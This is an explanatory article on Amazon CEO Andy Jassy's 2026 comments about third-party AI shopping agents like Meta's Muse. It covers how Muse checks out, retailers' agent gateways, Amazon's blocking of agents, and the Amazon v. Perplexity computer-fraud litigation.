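# Andy Jassy's October 2026 remarks on outside AI shopping agents such as Meta's Muse

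## What AI shopping agents are and how Muse buys things

On Amazon's earnings call on 29 October 2026, chief executive Andy Jassy said that few customers buy through other companies' AI shopping agents. He called the experience "still not great" and said it was no more convenient than going straight to a retailer. Jassy named no product, but Herrera (2026) connected the remark with Meta's Muse in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*. Meta had released Muse in September, and Amazon had blocked the agent from its store about a month before the call.

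An AI agent is a program that carries out a task of several steps for its user, whereas a chatbot answers questions. An AI shopping agent can search for products, compare their prices and place an order, as in the example in The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

### Chatbots, outside agents and retailers' own agents

Press reports tend to use "AI shopping" for three different things. The simplest is a chatbot that recommends products and sends the shopper to a store to pay. In January 2026, Walmart and Google announced such an arrangement for Gemini, Google's chatbot. Gemini shows Walmart products when they fit a question, and the shopper pays through Walmart's own checkout (Customer Experience Dive, 2026). OpenAI went further for a time with Instant Checkout, a feature for buying inside ChatGPT. The company has since shifted its effort towards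 helping people find products, according to 8th & Walton's *Sparky Links ChatGPT to Walmart Cart*, which summarizes a Retail Dive report.

An outside agent is a shopping agent that a company other than the retailer runs, and it places the order itself. Muse is one, and Claude Duet, from the AI company Anthropic, is another. Claude Duet entered preview on 21 October 2026. It works in the background across a user's connected apps and can buy things online once the user approves. Some rivals do less of the shopping. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Silicon Santa and the art of outsourcing Christmas shopping* (2026), Google's Universal Cart gathers products from several retailers and tracks price drops, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, at first only for some paying subscribers in the US, lets shoppers authorise orders.

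Shops also build their own shopping agents, such as Amazon's Alexa for Shopping and Walmart's Sparky. Sparky also runs inside ChatGPT, so a shopper can start with OpenAI's chatbot and end up dealing with Walmart's agent, which links the conversation to Walmart's payment, loyalty and account services. A Walmart executive said in Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision* that Walmart wanted its own presence in those conversations "rather than being invisible on the customer's journey."

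Jassy's "not great" referred only to outside agents. On the same call, he promoted Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's own assistant. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse* (Constantin, 2026) discusses the two together, but they are different products, and a large audience for a shop's own assistant is weak evidence about how well an outside agent works.

### One purchase by Muse, step by step

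Meta's launch post of 8 September, *Introducing Muse* (2026), is the main account of how Muse works. Muse is a general assistant that can shop, send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate a bill. Meta released it first in the United States, had added Canada by late October, and launched it in the UK on 24 November. Most people can use it free, and heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse carries no advertising. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring commerce as another source of revenue, so Meta has a financial reason to make the shopping work.

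A user starts a purchase by sending a message in the Muse app or WhatsApp. In an example from MoveTheNeedle.news, the user asks for a present for an uncle who likes woodworking and bad puns, costing under €50 including postage and arriving by Christmas Eve. The user can then close the app, because Muse does the work on another computer.

That computer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on Meta's servers. Each user's agent has its own, isolated from other users' machines. It contains a web browser, a file system and a terminal, which is a text window for entering commands. The user can watch the browser at work. Any passwords the user has shared are in secure storage on the same machine, and Meta says Muse can use them without seeing them.

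Muse then looks for the present much as the user would, opening shop pages and comparing listings. A second program, Sentinel, runs on the same machine but separately from Muse, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Ordinary browsing goes ahead without prompting the user. Meta's executives told Axios this is because people who have to approve every small step start approving by reflex, which undermines the safeguard.

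Before Muse buys anything, it shows the user the total and asks them to accept or reject the purchase in the chat. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land, which summarised notes by Meta's designers, the request appears on a fixed card with explicit accept and reject buttons because the designers thought conversation alone was too loose for a step that is hard to undo. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that Muse has to ask again for every order, even if the user has already linked a store account and stored a card.

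Payment can run through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. According to Stripe, Muse pays with the user's saved payment method at the more than one million businesses that accept Link, and for other businesses Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the purchase the user approved. Muse never receives the user's real card details, and neither does the shop when a virtual card is used. Muse records the transaction in a log that the user can read.

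Meta also says Muse is the first AI agent included in Link's purchase protections, which offer free cover for lost or damaged goods and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. The amount a buyer could claim is less clear. PPC Land found limits in pounds sterling on Link's help page, the highest being £1,000 for a refund, below a banner saying the feature was not available in the reader's region. Muse was available only in the United States at the time, so those limits may not apply to its users.

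### The checkout paths in Muse's code

The account so far comes largely from Meta and Stripe. It describes how Muse is designed to work but gives no figure for how often it buys the right item at the right price. About three hours after the launch, the entrepreneur Juozas Kaziukėnas provided some outside evidence of how it works by publishing an analysis of Muse's client code, the part of the software that runs on the user's side. Kaziukėnas found three checkout modes, which PPC Land reported as follows.

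| Checkout mode | What Muse does | Where it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | Drives an automated web browser and types card details into the shop's form | Almost any shop on the open web |
| Shopify | Exchanges data directly with Shopify's systems, "most likely" for payment by Shop Pay | Shops that run on Shopify |
| Stripe Link | Pays through the Link wallet | Sites that already use Stripe |

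Shopify supplies the software behind other merchants' online stores, and Shop Pay is its payment wallet. Muse uses a more structured mode when the shop's systems support one. In each mode, the user first chooses Allow or Deny, and a user who declines all three can finish the purchase on the merchant's own website. Kaziukėnas found that Muse also has a less structured and a more structured way to look for products. It can browse the web, which is slow and error-prone but possible almost anywhere, or it can use the Shopify Catalog, a structured database of merchants' goods, which gives exact results.

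Client code shows which purchase paths exist but not how many purchases use each one. The code also seems to have included features before they were available. It contained the Shopify mode on launch day, when Meta's post still listed Shop Pay as coming soon. Albu (2026) reported in *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* that the companies announced their agreement on 22 September. On 1 October, Kitson (2026), in *Meta's Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users*, still described the feature as upcoming. By the end of November, MoveTheNeedle.news described British users paying with details saved in Shop Pay. Muse therefore presumably did most of its buying through the browser and Link in its first weeks, so early impressions of it as a shopper probably reflect those clumsier methods.

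### Two routes into a shop

In these modes, an agent can make a purchase by operating the ordinary web page as a person would or by using a connection that the retailer provides. This is usually an application programming interface (API), which lets two programs exchange data in an agreed format without a web page. Stripe Link doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the interface belongs to the payment company and the agent may still have found the goods on an ordinary page.

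Using a retailer's web pages has an advantage for the agent's maker because the retailer doesn't have to do anything or even agree. Shared connections between agents and shops are still scarce. In January 2026, Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a common format for purchases by agents, with Shopify, Walmart, Target and others as partners. In May, Originality.ai scanned more than three million websites and found 26 that carried the protocol's files, PPC Land reports. That count covers only one protocol and probably understates how many shops agents can reach, because one agreement with a platform can open many shops. Shopify's deal with Meta extends to all Shopify stores, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta Muse partners with Shopify and gets blocked by Amazon*.

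When an agent shops through a retailer's web pages, the retailer sees mostly page loads, clicks and form entries from a browser in a data centre. It does not see the user's original request or the agent's comparison with other shops. Brent W. Peterson, who writes about agents in commerce, commented under Kaziukėnas's post that an agent typing card details into a form "looks like the spam bots they have been fighting for years." He argued that a merchant cannot tell a buying agent from a scraper, a program that copies a site's contents in bulk, unless the agent uses an interface that identifies it. By 22 September, two weeks after the launch, Amazon could recognise Muse and show its users a notice that unauthorized AI agents violate the store's Conditions of Use, the contract that Amazon's customers accept. PPC Land's description of the browser mode as indistinguishable from a person at a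 form therefore looks too strong.

When an agent of this kind visits, the retailer still sets prices and arranges the page, but sponsored listings, which sellers pay for, lose much of their value if no person sees them. The retailer's control over the agent itself is limited to allowing or blocking it. Kaziukėnas expected that "most website operators will just outright block" such agents, and thought that only purpose-built connections would last.

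The web page also works poorly for the agent. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that Walmart says its customer-facing site can be slow and error-prone for automated programs. Walmart was promoting an alternative at the time, but Kaziukėnas had already reached much the same view from the code. If outside agents give a poor experience, as Jassy complains, part of the cause may be that they use the web page, and the retailer decides whether to offer a better route.

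Walmart's alternative is the Agent Gateway, which it announced on 21 October 2026 for its own stores and for Sam's Club, its warehouse chain. It was to start as a trial for companies and developers. Walmart also promised to add Agent Profiles within a month. These let a customer register each AI assistant as a separate profile within a Walmart account, so its purchases are listed separately from the customer's own. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, and can delete the profile at any time. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. It also wrote terms of service for shopping by agents, according to MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026). The spending limit may make little difference for Muse, because Meta still requires approval of each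 purchase.

A connection like this lets the retailer see which agent is buying and for which customer, and gives it considerable influence over what the agent finds. Manic (2026) points out in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. The agent is therefore choosing from the seller's selection even when it seems to be searching on the user's behalf. The retailer can also keep using its usual sales methods. In announcing its Gemini arrangement on Business Wire, Walmart promised shoppers who link their accounts recommendations based on their past online and in-store purchases, and a single order that includes whatever was already in their Walmart cart. Outside platforms can search Shopify's catalog and build a cart, but the buyer pays in Shopify's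 own checkout, according to its developer page, *The world's best checkout. Anywhere*.

Connections also give retailers and platforms a say in which agents may trade. Manil Uppal, who works on commerce tools for agents, said in the same discussion that access to Shopify through the Universal Commerce Protocol requires two approvals, one from Shopify and one from each merchant's own system. Uppal argued that, in practice, this limits access to the largest platforms. Meta is large enough to get in, but a startup with a better agent might be too small.

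PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), published on the day of Jassy's call, described retailers each deciding whether and how to let agents in. Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify have signed up as Muse partners. Amazon joined the council that steers the Universal Commerce Protocol in April 2026, on the same day as Meta, but it has not become a Muse partner and has blocked Muse from its ordinary website. Muse therefore has no authorised way to shop at the largest online store in the United States.

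## What Jassy said on the call, before it and after it

Jassy began the sentence containing "still not great" by saying, "Few customers are doing much shopping this way yet," and ended it by comparing outside agents with researching a product on a retailer's own site or ordering it there with one click. Constantin reports that Jassy also said on the call that Amazon did "anticipate working with horizontal agents", his term for assistants that work across many shops. But he believed Alexa for Shopping would be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon."

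It is unclear whether Jassy had prepared these remarks or was answering an analyst. Herrera says only that he made them "during a call with analysts." The tidy phrasing suggests a script, since Jassy's spoken answer on the same subject a year earlier was much looser, but style is weak evidence. It would be useful to know, because a chief executive who raises a subject unprompted presumably thinks investors are worried about it.

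Amazon had reason to defend its retail business that day. Its online sales had grown only 2% in the quarter, the slowest rate since early 2023, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a report on the call for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Growth was slow partly because Amazon had moved its Prime Day sale into the previous quarter in most large markets. Jassy complained on the call that some people overlooked how much progress the retail business had made. He also said that outside agents were not the cause of weak advertising growth.

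Some of the wording in the coverage was the journalists' own. Herrera opens by saying that Jassy told investors not to worry about bots invading the store and making it useless, and Moore (2026), in *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy says he isn't worried*, put both ideas into a headline. Neither "worried" nor "useless" appears in the reports' quotations from Jassy. The paraphrase also changes the meaning, because Jassy was judging the agents as they stood that autumn, and a person can find today's agents poor and still worry about next year's. He judged all outside agents together, although they were at very early stages. Muse was seven weeks old, and Claude Duet had been in preview for eight days.

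### The argument in six claims

Constantin paraphrases one more point from the call, about what Amazon's assistant already knows of its customers. With that included, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Few customers do much of their shopping through outside agents so far.
2. The reason is that the experience is not good enough yet.
3. Using an outside agent is also no more convenient than going straight to the retailer.
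4. Amazon's own assistant already has a customer's purchase history, shipping address and payment details.
5. Amazon will at some point work with outside agents.
6. Alexa for Shopping will still be the main agent that people use to shop at Amazon.

Claims 1 to 4 describe the present, so someone could in principle check them. Claims 5 and 6 are forecasts, and Amazon has a good deal of control over whether they come true.

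Whether few people shop this way depends on what is counted, which Jassy did not specify. "Few" and "much" are vague, and he may have meant Amazon's customers or shoppers in general. A million buyers would be few compared with Amazon's customer base but a lot for a product launched in September. Amazon's own records would be a poor guide, because a store that blocks agents will record few purchases by them even if many of its customers would like to use one.

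The claim about experience combines a judgement of the agents' quality with an explanation of why people hold back from using them. Testers can check the judgement by giving agents shopping tasks and recording whether they buy the right item at the right price. The explanation is harder to check, because people may hold back for reasons that have little to do with quality. They may not have heard of these products, or may not trust software with a payment card. Some will have tried an agent at a shop that blocked it. That last reason applies to Amazon, where a Muse user in October would have run into the notice about unauthorized agents, a bad experience that Amazon itself caused.

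Convenience depends on what the shopper is trying to do. One-click ordering is very hard to beat for someone with an Amazon account who knows which product they want. With Muse, the same person has to write a message, wait, and then approve the total. Jassy's comparison therefore assumes the shopper has already chosen the shop. Research at one retailer covers only what that retailer lists, so someone looking for the woodworking uncle's present would have to repeat the search at each one, which is the work an outside agent is supposed to take over.

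Nobody is likely to dispute that Amazon's assistant has information about customers. Access to their accounts also lets it do tasks other than buying. Constantin lists several, including changing delivery instructions, answering questions about charges and refunds, and pausing a recurring delivery. An outside agent couldn't do any of these without a link to the account.

Amazon's advantage is less permanent than it sounds, however. Muse can already pay with saved details, and a user can tell it an address once. Only the purchase history is Amazon's alone, and Amazon could choose to share it with an outside assistant, as Walmart promised to do with Gemini. So the gap between Alexa for Shopping and an outside agent depends partly on what Amazon decides to share.

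Jassy predicted that Alexa for Shopping would lead among agents used "to shop Amazon," not that most people who shop with an agent would use Amazon's. If someone asks Muse for a present and Muse buys it from Walmart, Amazon loses the sale, but his forecast can still come true. Amazon could also make it come true by keeping every rival agent out of its store. The forecast's success would show that customers prefer Amazon's agent only if outside agents could use the store on similar terms.

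The poor performance of outside agents in 2026 does little to support the forecast either, because they may work well in a year. The forecast depends mostly on the customer data, which would still favour Amazon's assistant even if its rivals became excellent at everything else.

### The longer answer of October 2025

Jassy had made the case more fully a year earlier, before Muse existed. On the earnings call of 30 October 2025, John Blackledge, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, asked how Amazon thought about "agentic commerce", the industry's name for shopping through AI agents, and how it would serve customers who used agents to buy from it. Most of Jassy's answer was enthusiastic (Amazon, 2025).

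Jassy began by saying that few experiences are better than coming to Amazon for people who know what they want. People who don't, he said, may still do better in a physical shop, because a salesperson can answer questions and narrow the options. He expected AI to make that narrowing better online than it is in person. Later in the call he told another analyst that 80% to 85% of the world's retail sales still took place in physical stores and that AI would speed up their move online. On this view, agents enlarge Amazon's market regardless of who builds them.

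He then described two of Amazon's own efforts. One was Rufus, an assistant that Alexa for Shopping has since replaced. The other was Buy for Me, which shows customers products that Amazon does not stock and, if they ask, buys them on the other merchant's website. To that merchant, Buy for Me is an outside agent. Jassy said both efforts had been successful. A few sentences later, he turned to the failings of other companies' agents.

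Jassy said outside agents had no personalization and no shopping history, and that their delivery estimates were "frequently wrong" and their prices "often wrong." The first two complaints concern data that the retailer holds and the agents lack. Anyone could measure the errors in the other two by comparing the agents' estimates and prices with the product page.

Amazon may also have been responsible for some of the errors. Modern Retail's *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner* (2025) reports that Amazon was blocking shopping agents from scraping its site while expecting to partner with them. An agent that cannot read the current page has to rely on an older or second-hand copy, which will often be wrong because prices and delivery dates change frequently. Jassy's four complaints probably described what shoppers saw fairly, but they are weaker as a reason to keep agents out, because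 better access is the obvious remedy for all of them.

In the same answer, Jassy also gave his most concrete evidence that few people shopped this way. He said search engines accounted for a very small part of Amazon's referral traffic, meaning visits that begin with a link on another site, and that third-party agents were "a very small subset of that." Referral traffic excludes people who ask a chatbot what to buy and then open the Amazon app themselves, as well as everything that agents buy elsewhere.

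Jassy also said outside agents reminded him of the time when search first became a way to discover products, and retailers and search companies "had to kind of figure out the right way to work together." The comparison is hopeful for the makers of agents, since Amazon and the search engines reached an arrangement. It is imperfect because an agent that completes the order itself doesn't bring the shopper to the store, as a search engine does.

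This may explain Jassy's second condition. Besides a better customer experience, he wanted what CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* gives as "the right exchange of value". He did not explain the phrase. It could mean a commission, a share of advertising revenue, or data about what the customer had asked the agent for. In any case, the condition is commercial, and an agent that got every price and delivery date right could still fail to meet it.

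In the October 2026 remarks that Herrera and Constantin quote, Jassy no longer complains about wrong prices and wrong delivery dates, and instead makes the broader complaint "still not great." Agents might have been making those mistakes less often, or Jassy might only have been speaking more briefly. The broader complaint is harder to refute, because an agent maker could answer "the prices are often wrong" with an error rate, but there is no agreed measure of "great."

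Jassy also changed how he used shopping history in his argument. In 2025 he treated outside agents' lack of it as a defect that Amazon and its future partners would have to fix. In 2026 he gave Amazon's possession of it as the reason to expect the company's own assistant to win. This suggests a shift from sharing the history with outside agents to keeping it. His ambition for the in-house product had grown too. In his answer to Blackledge, he had presented Rufus as one effort among several and had not forecast which agent would lead.

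### The three calls in between

Spending on data centres dominated the call of 5 February 2026. Amazon's plan to invest about $200 billion that year was widely repeated afterwards, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending* (2026). The article also found that the results showed Amazon's own push into shopping by AI agent.

PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* (2026) paraphrases Jassy as saying on the April call that AI agents were a work in progress. He was describing the technology in general, so the remark is weak evidence of what he then thought about other companies' shopping agents. That spring Amazon joined the Universal Commerce Protocol's council, which suggested an interest in common rules for agents, but in May it also launched its own Alexa for Shopping.

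By 30 July PYMNTS was describing Amazon's use of agents in shopping, workplace tools, contact centres and security. Analysts on the second-quarter call showed little interest in the shopping agents. StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a summary of the questions, lists five exchanges. Four were about the cloud business, its data centres and its chips, and the fifth was about groceries and same-day delivery. Meta did not release Muse until more than a month later.

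On the July call, Jassy also talked at length about what any agent needs to work. He was promoting AgentCore, a service from Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), for companies that build agents. He said an agent needs a secure place to run, a memory to hold context, an identity that lets it act for a user, tools and data to connect to, and some way for its owner to watch what it does. Amazon had recently added a payments feature "so agents can execute transactions autonomously."

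Much of this list matches what Jassy had found missing in outside shopping agents. Shopping history is a form of memory, and correct prices depend on a connection to the store's data. He evidently regards these as engineering problems with known solutions, some of which Amazon sells. On the October 2026 call, where he made the "not great" remark, he said that AgentCore had tens of thousands of customers, and that they had deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined. Those figures would be hard to reconcile with a general doubt about whether agents work, and Jassy's doubts concern the agents that other companies send to Amazon's store.

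Some of those companies are also among Amazon's largest customers. Jassy said in July that Anthropic and OpenAI had both committed to using Amazon's Trainium chips on a very large scale for several years. Anthropic makes Claude Duet, and OpenAI makes an agent called Dots that can also shop. If Amazon is negotiating with them over access to its store, it is presumably considering their chip business as well as shopping.

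### The door left open in November

Jassy returned to the subject on 17 November 2026, at the news outlet Semafor's conference on Silicon Valley and the world. What follows draws on a detailed account in Chinese, IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026), so his exact English words may differ.

Jassy said he did not think Amazon had ever ruled out opening its store to outside agents. Before that could happen, he said, customers had to get a good experience, which they did not yet, and the two sides had to exchange value fairly. He added that Amazon was in talks with all the companies concerned. *亚马逊首席执行官安迪·贾西在谈及不向AI代理开放亚马逊网站时* (2026), a newsflash from 新浪财经, also reported his statement about the talks and his condition about customer experience.

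Jassy's position had barely changed since October 2025. In both years he said talks were under way, expected or at least allowed for a partnership, and asked for a better experience and a suitable exchange of value, but he gave no date. Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, and IT之家 reports that some users of Dots and another agent, Instinct, had trouble when those agents tried to shop on Amazon for them. Amazon said it applied the same policy to all outside agents.

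Jassy also said that every retailer should have the right to decide how it deals with AI agents. Under that principle, Amazon could keep refusing even an agent that never made a mistake. The principle would presumably also protect other merchants, including those whose websites Buy for Me visits to place orders for Amazon's customers.

He also said he personally expected people to shop mainly through an agent that works with a retailer they already like. A shopper should be able to tell the app to buy their usual deodorant, and the app should do it using the past orders, address and payment details it already has. Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me also draw on a profile of each customer that Amazon calls "About You", IT之家 reports.

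Deodorant is a favourable example for Amazon because it is a repeat purchase, so the order history shows which product to buy. In 2025, Jassy distinguished shopping trips on which people already know what they want from those on which they need help choosing. He thought Amazon was hard to beat on the first kind, which includes buying deodorant, and expected AI to transform the second. When people need help choosing, past orders are less useful and an agent that can search many shops has more to offer. Jassy's example therefore supports the forecast for reorders but doesn't show whether it holds for presents, furniture or a first camera.

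Jassy has not rejected outside agents for good. His use of "yet" and "still" in October left open the possibility that they would improve, and in November he explicitly declined to rule them out. This has had little practical effect so far, because a customer who wants to use Muse on Amazon gets the same result as if Jassy had rejected outside agents permanently.

How much Jassy's openness to outside agents matters depends on his conditions, and other retailers have set clearer ones. Home Depot's chief information officer told Business Insider that its online store would accept AI agents that identify themselves before they start to shop, IT之家 reports. An agent maker can comply with that. Jassy has not said what error rate would count as a good experience, or what payment or data would make an exchange fair. Meta has been vague about terms too. In the week before the October call, its chief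 executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that not every company wants to be an early adopter and promised to work with them "on the terms that makes sense for them."

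## How Amazon blocked Muse and what the courts have said

Amazon and Meta had failed to agree on terms a month before Zuckerberg made that promise. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking the agent on the evening of 20 September 2026, twelve days after Muse's launch. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported the block that night and gave Amazon's reasons as security, privacy and transparency.

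A customer who sent Muse to Amazon now got a popup that said, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The popup added that Amazon's customers had agreed to those conditions, so Amazon was telling the customer, not Meta, that someone was breaking a contract. The customer could presumably still order the item by hand, because the block applied to the agent.

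Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, told Bloomberg that apps offering to buy from other businesses should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part. Meta did not respond when Bloomberg, Business Insider and GeekWire asked for comment. Its launch post, written before the block, included a passage about passwords that was the closest thing to a reply.

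Later that week, TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. The article quotes no Amazon statement about either company, and PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* had reported in the spring that Amazon had already blocked dozens of outside agents, including ChatGPT. TechSpot is probably right that Amazon blocks both companies' agents, since Amazon has a single policy for all outside agents. But the word "plans" in its headline suggests a new campaign against two named rivals, and there is little evidence for that.

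### Amazon's objections and the replies

Amazon had already raised most of its objections against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet web browser includes a shopping agent called the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, so Perplexity has had to answer in court and has said much more than Meta.

One of Amazon's objections is that the agents hide what they are. Amazon told GeekWire that Meta never said Muse would visit the store and that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. It made the same complaint about Perplexity's Comet. Perplexity replied that companies "have no right to discriminate against users based on which AI they've chosen", according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). That is an argument against blocking agents, but it does little to explain why an agent should pass for a person. An agent's maker can identify it with almost no effort, and Home Depot also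 asks agents to identify themselves.

An agent that identifies itself can still be blocked. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse altogether, not just to label Muse's visits. Hendrickson's statement includes both demands, that agents operate openly and that they respect a refusal, so an agent that identified itself would still have had to leave if refused. Perplexity had good reason to expect that labeling its agent would lead to a block.

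Amazon's security objection is that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta's launch post said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" because they are kept in secure storage. Both accounts can be true, although TechSpot thought they partly contradicted each other. Amazon objects to the passwords being on a machine that Meta runs, while Meta's assurance is about what the AI model can read. A customer who trusts Meta's storage may be content with that, but Amazon can't check the storage and would have to deal with the customer if someone broke into it.

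The worry with Comet was that its Assistant sends screenshots of the customer's screen to Perplexity's servers, and these can include private account pages. In its appeal brief, summarised in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity said that it used the screenshots only to carry out the task and fix software errors, and that it deleted them automatically within 30 days. It also said that the Assistant never sends more than the user can see in the browser window. This limits the data, but an order history or delivery address is visible whenever the relevant page is open.

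Amazon's privacy complaint, which it made to Business Insider, is that Muse scrapes account data. "Scraping" could mean copying a customer's whole order history to Meta, or reading one page because the customer asked when a parcel would arrive. It is hard to object to the second on the customer's behalf. Meta has not said publicly how much account data Muse keeps from a visit to a shop.

Amazon also says that agents make shopping worse because they bypass the personalised parts of its pages, so customers see products chosen without regard to their history. In the suit against Perplexity, Amazon added that Comet did not let people shop for the best prices and misappropriated the benefits of Prime, its paid membership scheme, according to Customer Experience Dive. Perplexity answered that Amazon's real concern was advertising, because "AI agents don't have eyeballs", according to a filing quoted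 by Courthouse News. Amazon disputed this and said it feared a "degraded shopping experience", FindLaw reports. Amazon may have both motives. But even if the experience is worse, customers who choose an agent have presumably accepted some loss of personalisation in return for not doing the shopping themselves.

The remaining objection is that even a well-behaved agent should respect a store's wishes. Hendrickson compared Muse with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which she said have the same duty to restaurants and airlines. Perplexity compares its agent with a person's own assistant, and accused Amazon of denying people the right "to hire labor". Muse partly fits both comparisons. Like a delivery app, it is a service from a large company that hopes to earn money from commerce, but it also shops with the customer's own account at the customer's request, as a personal assistant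 would.

Civil liberties groups were more concerned about what else a retailer could forbid on the same principle. ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists browser extensions that block sponsored posts or track prices, tools that translate pages, and screen readers for people with low vision. These also change how a customer uses a site without asking its owner. Most don't place orders, so a rule about purchases might not affect them. They would be at greater risk if a court based its rule only on the owner's permission.

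### Four ways to keep an agent out

Amazon has asked agents to stay away, tried to stop them by technical means, forbidden them by contract, and sued under anti-hacking law.

A website's owner can ask automated visitors to stay away by naming them in a public file called robots.txt. In 2025 Amazon listed AI companies' crawlers in its file, including ones run by Google, Meta and OpenAI. A crawler is a program that moves through a site and copies its pages, for example to build a search index or train a model. It normally uses a fixed name, and its operator decides whether to obey the file.

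Slobodan Manic, writing in Search Engine Journal in September 2026, argued that robots.txt could not have stopped Muse. Muse visits a shop through a browser when a user asks it for something. If it does not identify itself, as Amazon says, a robots.txt rule has no name to match. Even a rule that named Muse would only have been a request, and Meta had already refused a direct request from Amazon.

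Technical blocking works without the visitor's consent, but the retailer has to recognise the agent first. The easiest sign is the user-agent string, a line of text that gives each website the browser's name and version. In its complaint, Amazon alleged that Comet sent the same string as Google Chrome, so its visits looked like a person's. Amazon also said that other browsers with built-in agents use their own strings, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which quotes the complaint.

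If an agent isn't accurately labelled, the retailer has to detect it from other signs, which the agent's maker can change. In a letter to Perplexity dated 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) wrote that it had put up a barrier against Comet in August and that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that got round it. Amazon also told the court that it had needed new detection systems to filter out Comet's traffic. Muse may be easier to detect because its visits come from Meta's computers, not from people's homes.

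Amazon's Conditions of Use can forbid conduct that technical barriers fail to stop. They include what the letter calls Agent Terms, which require AI agents to act transparently in the store. But a contract generally binds only those who have agreed to it. Amazon's customers have agreed to the conditions, but it is much less clear whether the company behind a customer's agent has.

Anti-hacking law has no such gap, because it applies to everyone. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. It is a criminal law, but a company harmed by a violation can also sue under it. The company must show, among other things, that the defendant accessed a computer without authorization and caused at least $5,000 in losses. California has a similar and somewhat broader law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. A retailer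 that won under these laws could get a court order barring the agent's maker from its site, and would not have to catch each visit itself. Amazon therefore based its case against Perplexity on these laws.

### From the lawsuit to the appeal

Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). After the failed block in August 2025 and the October letter, Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in northern California in early November, accusing it of covertly entering customers' accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing. Perplexity said that Amazon was using its market dominance to stifle competition, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025).

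Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is under way. It had to persuade the judge that it was likely to win the case and that fairness and the public interest favoured an early order. Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots* (2026) described it as a temporary stop to Comet's purchases on Amazon.

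Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. The distinction came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals decision about a company that accessed Facebook through users' accounts. On Chesney's reading, a customer can share a password but cannot authorize access to Amazon's computers once Amazon has refused it, so Amazon could keep out any agent by sending its maker a letter.

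The order was due to start on 17 March but never took effect. That day, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had paused it. Judges Eric Miller and Patrick Bumatay granted the pause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). A different panel of three judges then heard the appeal.

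The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief in the case arguing that Perplexity itself did not enter Amazon's computers. News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group, filed one supporting Amazon. Publishers have their own disputes with AI companies over automated visits, so they had a stake in how much control the court would give website owners.

At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung said much of the case depended on finding the proper analogy. He suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers itself. That comparison would have helped Amazon, because it treats Perplexity as the one entering, even with a key from the user. Judge John Hinderaker remarked that the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

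### Who "accesses" Amazon's computers

The panel ruled for Perplexity on 4 August 2026 and vacated, or cancelled, the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first ruling by a federal appeals court on how computer fraud laws apply to AI agents. The panel considered who had entered Amazon's computers rather than whether Amazon's refusal outweighed the customer's permission.

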